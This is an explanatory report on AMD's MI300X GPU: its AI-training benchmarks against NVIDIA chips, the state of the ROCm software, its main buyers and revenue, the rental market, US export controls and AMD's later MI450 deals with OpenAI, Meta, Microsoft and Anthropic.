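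Several of the testers' choices helped AMD. They gave each MI300X a larger batch than each NVIDIA chip, which raises throughput, but did not measure whether the model then needed more text to learn as much. They also reported AMD's results after months of software fixes, but used publicly available software for NVIDIA's. AMD's venture arm is an investor in TensorWave, which supplied some of the computers, so TensorWave had no reason to make AMD look bad.

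The testers also did not train any model to completion. Four layers of a 70-billion-parameter model represent its arithmetic reasonably well, because all the layers are alike and large training runs often place only a few on each server. But short runs on one or two servers miss the failures and delays that occur when a cluster runs for weeks. The testers acknowledged that the best test would be a company's real training code on 512 to 1,024 GPUs. They corrected two of their own errors, one in the formula for operations per token and one in how they split models across GPUs, and reran every test.

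### AMD's response

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, contacted SemiAnalysis within hours of publication. The next morning, the testers spent about an hour and a half on a call with her and her engineers, going through dozens of bug reports. According to Patel and colleagues, she acknowledged the gaps in ROCm and asked detailed questions. According to an update to The Decoder's *AMD's software woes leave Nvidia unchallenged in AI chip market, study finds* (2024), Patel said many changes were already in development. SemiAnalysis has since taken credit for several of AMD's improvements, though some may have come anyway.

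In 2024 AMD's press department would not admit to any major software problems, but in 2025 the company acknowledged that ROCm had many more bugs than NVIDIA's software. In January it set up a developer relations team under Anush Elangovan, its head of AI software, who answered complaints on social media himself. The team had almost no other full-time staff at first.

By April 2025, AMD had added MI300X machines to PyTorch's continuous integration (CI) testing, including a test that tracks the speed of compiled models after each change. AMD supplied these machines, while Meta paid for the NVIDIA ones. One set of compiler tests, for inputs of varying size, still passed only 77% of the time on AMD's chips, compared with more than 90% on NVIDIA's. AMD also planned to open a cloud service in June where developers could try its GPUs. Google had offered similar access to its own AI chips, which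 outside researchers had used to train the well-known open model GPT-J.

RCCL improved more slowly. It gained a faster method for sending data, which NVIDIA's library already had, more than a year after the MI300X went into production. RCCL began as a copy of NVIDIA's library, so each time NVIDIA reworks the original, AMD's engineers must spend thousands of hours carrying the changes over. AMD was planning to rewrite RCCL from scratch.

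Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis said AMD paid its AI software engineers much less than NVIDIA and the AI laboratories did, and that its management failed to see this because it compared salaries with those at chip and network companies such as Arm and Cisco. They based this mostly on conversations with engineers and gave no salary figures. AMD said it rented about 8,000 MI300-series GPUs for internal use. SemiAnalysis put the number reliably available at 3,000 to 4,000, because AMD rented many of them for short bursts. Most of the contracts ran for less than a year, which also raised doubts about whether AMD would still have enough MI300Xs to support its customers in 2027.

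### MLPerf Training and Zyphra's model

MLPerf Training, the companion to MLPerf Inference, measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set quality, so a larger batch that slows learning brings no advantage. By December 2024, NVIDIA had submitted results using more than 11,000 H100s. AMD had submitted none, although it ran the benchmark internally, and Patel and colleagues suspected that those results were weak. AMD first entered in June 2025, with a test that fine-tunes Llama 2 70B. Fine-tuning adapts a finished model and takes far less computing than training one from scratch, so the entry did not show how AMD's chips would perform in a long run on many servers.

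*Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run, in which the AI company Zyphra trained a model called ZAYA1 on MI300Xs connected by Pollara cards in IBM's cloud. ZAYA1 is a mixture of experts with 8.3 billion parameters and uses 760 million of them for each token. Zyphra trained it on 12 trillion tokens in two main phases and about 2 trillion more afterwards. ZAYA1 scored 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 47% for Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, but scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B on general knowledge.

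The MI300X had enough memory for each GPU to hold a full copy of the model's weights, so Zyphra did not have to split layers between GPUs. It spread only the optimiser's working data across them. When the engineers later trained on longer texts, they had to divide each text between GPUs and ran into the slow links between pairs of GPUs. They advise splitting work over all eight GPUs in a server or not at all.

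Much of the manual work needed in 2024 was still necessary. Zyphra's engineers searched for matrix sizes that ran fast, chose the model's dimensions to match, and built tables listing which rocBLAS or hipBLASLt algorithm to use for each size. They wrote their own routines for the optimiser and for normalisation, a step in every layer, because the version adapted from NVIDIA's code was too slow. They also dealt with network links that dropped out for one to three minutes, and with a faulty GPU that silently corrupted data about once a week until they found it. Large clusters of any make have such failures, and the paper gives no comparable rate for NVIDIA clusters.

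Anthony and colleagues conclude that AMD's hardware and software are mature enough for large-scale training. Three of them work at AMD and four at IBM, which supplied the cluster. Their results show that a skilled team could complete a long run on MI300Xs and get a good model, but not how its speed and cost compared with the same run on H100s. The model's scores don't help with that comparison, because they depend on its data and design rather than on the chip. The run was also modest in size. At six operations per active weight per token, it took about 6.5 × 10²² operations, less than a tenth of what Meta needed to train Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens.

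### The Erlangen measurements of 2026

*AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from the computing centre of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, directly compared training speed and energy use at different power limits, with four GPUs of each kind working together. The table gives the results at each chip's highest power limit.

| Training task | H100, 700 W | H200, 700 W | MI300X, 750 W | MI300X relative to H100 |
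|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images per second | 1,479 | 2,149 | 1,525 | 103% |
| ViT-L/16, images per second | 306 | 359 | 207 | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion v2, images per second | 43.3 | 57.3 | 48.9 | 113% |
| Llama 3 8B, tokens per second | 30,271 | 34,107 | 16,843 | 56% |

The MI300X narrowly beat the H100 on ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier without attention, and on Stable Diffusion, which generates images, though the H100 tested was a variant with slower memory than the usual one (2.4 TB/s instead of 3.35 TB/s). The MI300X was far behind on ViT-L/16 and Llama, which consist mainly of transformer layers with attention. The researchers suspected that the attention libraries lacked AMD-specific optimisation, which had also been a weakness in 2024.

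The paper labels all these figures as rates per GPU, but the Llama figures can't be. Llama 3 8B has about 7.5 billion weights, excluding the input embedding table, so training at 30,271 tokens per second would take about 1,360 TFLOP/s, well above the H100's BF16 peak of 989. The Llama figures are probably totals for four GPUs, which would mean about 340 TFLOP/s for each H100 and 190 for each MI300X. The ratio between them would not change.

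However, the setup may have slowed AMD's chips considerably. The researchers did no tuning for them and note that PyTorch tools often default to more cautious number formats on AMD hardware, but they did not test how much this mattered. The MI300X's peak speed in TensorFloat-32, a more precise format than BF16, is only half its BF16 peak, so a difference in format alone could account for most of the gap on Llama. The results are a fair guide to the performance a university user gets without special effort, but not to the chip's full capability. Such a user would also have waited up to 15 minutes for AMD's software to start training.

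SemiAnalysis had become much more optimistic by July 2026. Shan and colleagues wrote that the firm had given AMD no chance of catching up when it published the first article, but now saw "a great chance of success" if AMD solved two problems. The 2024 article was less bleak than this suggests, since SemiAnalysis had written in it that AMD could become competitive in training if it invested in software and testing. The new assessment is based almost entirely on inference and newer chips, and SemiAnalysis did not repeat its training tests on the MI300X.

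The two problems were production of AMD's next server rack and the continuing shortage of GPUs for AMD's own engineers. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs that month and expected 6,000 more GPUs later in the year, but Shan and colleagues estimated that it would still have less than a tenth of NVIDIA's stable internal capacity. Demand was also rising, because engineers now ran dozens of AI coding agents at once, and each agent needed GPUs to test its code.

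## Who bought the MI300X and what it earned AMD

AMD sold most of its MI300Xs to a few very large companies, which used them mainly for inference. A company that runs a handful of models on thousands of chips can afford engineers to tune the software for each model. Patel and colleagues observed in 2024 that AMD's customers tended to use the chip only for inference, with hand-written routines, and that it performed poorly in other uses. Companies without such engineers had less reason to buy it.

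### Microsoft, Meta and Oracle

Microsoft announced its ND MI300X v5 machines in November 2023, three weeks before AMD launched the chip, and opened them to customers of its Azure cloud in May 2024. Each machine has eight MI300Xs. Microsoft also used the chips to run OpenAI's models for Azure customers. Scott Guthrie, who heads Microsoft's cloud business, said in May 2024 that the MI300X was the most cost-effective GPU available for this work.

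Meta said at AMD's launch event in December 2023 that it would use the MI300X for inference. By October 2024 it was using MI300Xs to serve all live traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model at the time. That model benefited more than most from the chip's large memory. At the end of 2024, Meta was still not using the chip for production training.

Oracle announced its plans at the same event and began renting out bare-metal MI300X servers in September 2024. Each customer gets a whole machine, without Oracle's software dividing it up. Oracle offered clusters of up to 16,384 GPUs, but that is the size its network could support, not the number of chips it bought. The list price was $6 per GPU per hour.

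None of the three published how many chips it had bought. The research firm Omdia estimated 2024 purchases from companies' capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers, and the *Financial Times* reported the estimates that December.

| | AMD MI300 chips | NVIDIA Hopper chips (H100 family) | AMD's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 173,000 | 224,000 | 44% |
| Microsoft | 96,000 | 485,000 | 17% |

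These estimates are roughly consistent with AMD's revenue. In early 2024, Citi's analysts thought Microsoft paid about $10,000 per chip and other customers about $15,000. At those prices, the two companies would have spent about $3.6 billion, or about 70% of AMD's data-centre GPU revenue that year. The unit counts and prices could each easily be off by a fifth, but AMD clearly depended on these two customers.

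### Revenue

AMD's executives first forecast in October 2023 that data-centre GPUs would bring in $2 billion in 2024. They raised the forecast to $3.5 billion in January 2024, $4 billion in April, $4.5 billion in July and $5 billion in October. Actual revenue was a little over $5 billion. That covers all Instinct GPUs, including the MI300A for scientific computing and the version of the MI300X for China, so the MI300X itself earned somewhat less.

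AMD's forecast more than doubled in a year, but investors had expected $6 to 8 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. They said investors based this figure on AMD's agreements with suppliers for memory and for the advanced packaging that joins the chiplets. Such agreements show roughly how many chips a company could build, but not how many its customers will order. Patel and colleagues attributed the shortfall partly to Microsoft, which was disappointed early in 2024 and did not place follow-on orders.

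NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in its financial year to January 2025 was $115 billion, about 23 times AMD's GPU revenue. That includes about $13 billion of networking equipment, without which the ratio would be about 20.

In February 2025 AMD declined to forecast GPU sales for the year. Lisa Su said only that sales in the first half would be about the same as in the second half of 2024, and that the business would reach tens of billions of dollars a year in the longer term. Since then, AMD's quarterly results have combined revenue from GPUs and EPYC server processors in a single Data Center figure. AMD (2025) reported total revenue of $9.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025, by which time its GPU growth came from the newer MI350 series.

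Revenue in AMD's data center segment was $8.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double that of a year earlier, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. AMD attributed the growth to demand for EPYC processors and the launch of the MI450 series. Su said that server sales to both cloud companies and other businesses more than doubled, according to Kovar (2026), in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*. Processor revenue therefore probably grew by more than 100%, which would mean that the rest of the segment, mostly GPUs, grew by less than 97%.

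Even with processors included, AMD's data-centre segment earned only a sixth of the $51 billion that NVIDIA's data-centre business had earned a year earlier, in the quarter to October 2025.

### Price, networking and the rental market

The MI300X appealed to buyers mainly because it cost less to buy and connect. Patel and colleagues compared a cluster of 16,000 MI300Xs on Ethernet with one of 16,000 H200s on NVIDIA's InfiniBand. Nearly 40% of the MI300X cluster's saving came from the network and the rest from the cheaper GPUs. The largest price difference within the network was in the transceivers, which convert electrical signals to light and back at each end of a cable. NVIDIA charged two to three times as much for them as other makers did.

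Microsoft saved only on the chips, not the network, because it connected its ND MI300X v5 machines with NVIDIA's InfiniBand. For buyers who trained models with AMD's public software, the MI300X's lower cost did not make up for its lower speed. Patel and colleagues found that the MI300X did more training per dollar than NVIDIA's chips when it ran the custom development builds.

In spring 2025, Chen and colleagues found over a hundred cloud companies renting out NVIDIA's GPUs on contracts of less than six months, but only a handful renting out AMD's. On a one-month contract, an H200 cost about $2.50 an hour and an MI300X slightly more. To match the H200's cost per token, the MI300X would have needed to rent for $1.90 an hour for chat and translation, and $2.10 to $2.40 for reasoning and summarising. At $2.50 an hour, chat work therefore cost about a third more per token on an MI300X than on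 an H200.

The high rental prices reflected scarce supply more than the cost of running the chips. Chen and colleagues estimated that AMD paid $1.50 an hour for each MI300X it rented for its own developers, well below the price at which the chip would have been competitive. A large customer with a long contract could presumably negotiate a similar rate, but a start-up that wanted 16 GPUs for a month could not.

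Few small companies wanted AMD's chips at those prices, so cloud companies had little reason to stock them. The resulting lack of competition kept prices high and demand low, which also left AMD with fewer outside users to find faults in its software.

### Why repeat orders were uneven

Microsoft bought the MI300X but, according to Shan and colleagues, skipped both the MI325X and the MI355X because Samsung's high-bandwidth memory from 2023 was unreliable and AMD's software was poor. They date the decision to 2023, which seems too early, since AMD only launched the MI300X in December of that year. The earlier SemiAnalysis article dated Microsoft's disappointment to early 2024, which fits the sales record better.

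Neither company has confirmed this account. Guthrie's praise in May 2024 partly contradicts it, although a chip can be cheap to run for one model and still cause trouble in other ways. AMD said in June 2025 that Microsoft was still running both its own models and open ones on MI300Xs in production. In a July blog post also under Guthrie's name, Microsoft (2026) described its work with AMD as a close collaboration and did not mention the missing generations. The jump in machine names from ND MI300X v5 to the new ND MI455X v7 fits the claim that Microsoft skipped something. SemiAnalysis is the only source for the complaint about Samsung's memory.

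AMD meant the MI325X, an MI300X with more and faster memory, to compete with the H200, which began shipping in the third quarter of 2024. AMD planned to ship the MI325X in the same quarter but, Chen and colleagues report, did not ship it in volume until the second quarter of 2025. By then NVIDIA had been delivering the much faster B200 for a quarter, and most customers chose that. Meta was the only very large cloud operator to buy the MI325X in large numbers. Chen and colleagues estimated that AMD's share of the market, which had grown steadily since early 2023, fell in the first quarter of 2025 as NVIDIA increased production of B200-generation chips.

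### Export controls and the MI308

Since October 2023, US rules have required a licence to sell chips as fast as the MI300X to China. AMD therefore made a slower version, the MI308, just as NVIDIA had made the H20. In April 2025 the US government extended the licence requirement to both chips.

AMD was left with chips it could not sell. In the second quarter of 2025 it recorded an $800 million charge for MI308 inventory and related costs (AMD, 2026). Without the charge, it would have made an operating profit of $666 million instead of a loss of $134 million. AMD also expected the controls to cost it about $1.5 billion in revenue over 2025, more than a quarter of its GPU sales in 2024.

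In August 2025 the US government agreed to license MI308 sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. AMD had no MI308 revenue from China in the third quarter of that year and about $390 million in the fourth.

In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering licences to export somewhat faster chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have less than 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth and score below 21,000, calculated by multiplying its speed in TFLOP/s by the number of bits in the format. The MI300X is under both limits, with 5.3 TB/s of bandwidth and a score of 1,307 × 16, or about 20,900. Sellers must also meet conditions such as independent testing in the United States and enough supply for American customers. The full MI300X became eligible for sale to China two years after its launch, when AMD's leading customers had moved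 on to later chips.

### Later commitments to AMD's newer chips

Between October 2025 and July 2026, AMD announced much larger deals for its MI450 series. The main product is Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs connected by switches, which corrects the MI300X's weakness in communication between small groups of GPUs. Shan and colleagues give the total link speed as 1.8 TB/s per GPU in each direction. The companies measure the larger orders in gigawatts, the electrical power that the equipment will draw.

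| Customer | Announced | Commitment | Shares or investment | Earlier AMD GPUs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 6 GW | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | MI300X, MI350X |
| Meta | February 2026 | Up to 6 GW | Warrant for up to 160 million AMD shares | MI300 and MI350 series |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | Helios "at scale", no figure | None announced | MI300X |
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Up to 2 GW | AMD to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic | MI355X |

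A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, which for OpenAI is one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages, the first at one gigawatt of deployed GPUs and the last at six, provided that AMD's share price reaches certain targets and OpenAI meets technical and commercial milestones (AMD, 2025). Meta's warrant works in much the same way.

Shan and colleagues treat the warrants as a discount, which they calculate at up to 105% of what the customer pays for the equipment. At the final target share price of $600, 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion, which implies an equipment bill of about $91 billion. OpenAI and Meta get the full discount only if they buy all six gigawatts and AMD's share price reaches the target.

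The two warrants could add 320 million shares to the roughly 1.63 billion AMD had in mid-2026, which would reduce existing shareholders' stake to about 84% of the company. The warrants already affect AMD's accounts. Blackwood reports that their estimated value changed by $1.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Tom's Hardware's *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* points out that the Anthropic deal has the opposite structure, with AMD investing in its customer rather than giving the customer a stake in AMD. In both cases AMD gives up something besides chips to win the order, so the size of these deals is not a reliable measure of how much buyers prefer its hardware.

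Experience with the MI300X probably mattered most for Meta, which ran its largest model on the chip, was the main large buyer of the MI325X, and then bought the MI350 series. AMD (2026) described Meta's deployments of the MI300 and MI350 series as significant. Yet most of Meta's new order is for a custom chip without the large memory that had made the MI300X useful to it. According to Shan and colleagues, it has half as many compute dies as the MI455X, and six memory stacks instead of twelve, each with eight layers instead of twelve. That works out at 144 GB, compared with 432 GB for the MI455X and 192 GB for the MI300X. Meta's recommendation teams chose this design for the systems that select posts and advertisements. Shan and colleagues expect the design to limit AMD's sales to Meta, because the group that develops Meta's language models has no interest in it.

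AMD says its joint work with OpenAI on hardware and software began with the MI300X. OpenAI's models ran on the chip in Azure, so OpenAI had some evidence that AMD's hardware could serve them in production. But that test was small compared with a six-gigawatt order, and the warrant gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to place the order.

Microsoft returned to AMD despite its reported problems with the MI300X. AMD (2026) says Microsoft will use Helios racks to run the most advanced models for itself, its AI customers and Azure's own services. Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user of these racks. If so, the order may reflect OpenAI's need for computing power more than a change in Microsoft's opinion of AMD.

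Anthropic's order has no visible connection to the MI300X. In its announcement, AMD mentions only Anthropic's existing use of the MI355X. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of computing, said the value of diverse hardware was one reason for the deal. He also described using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to get the company's inference software running on AMD's chips over a weekend. If AI can do that work so quickly, new customers depend much less on years of ROCm experience than Microsoft and Meta did in 2024.
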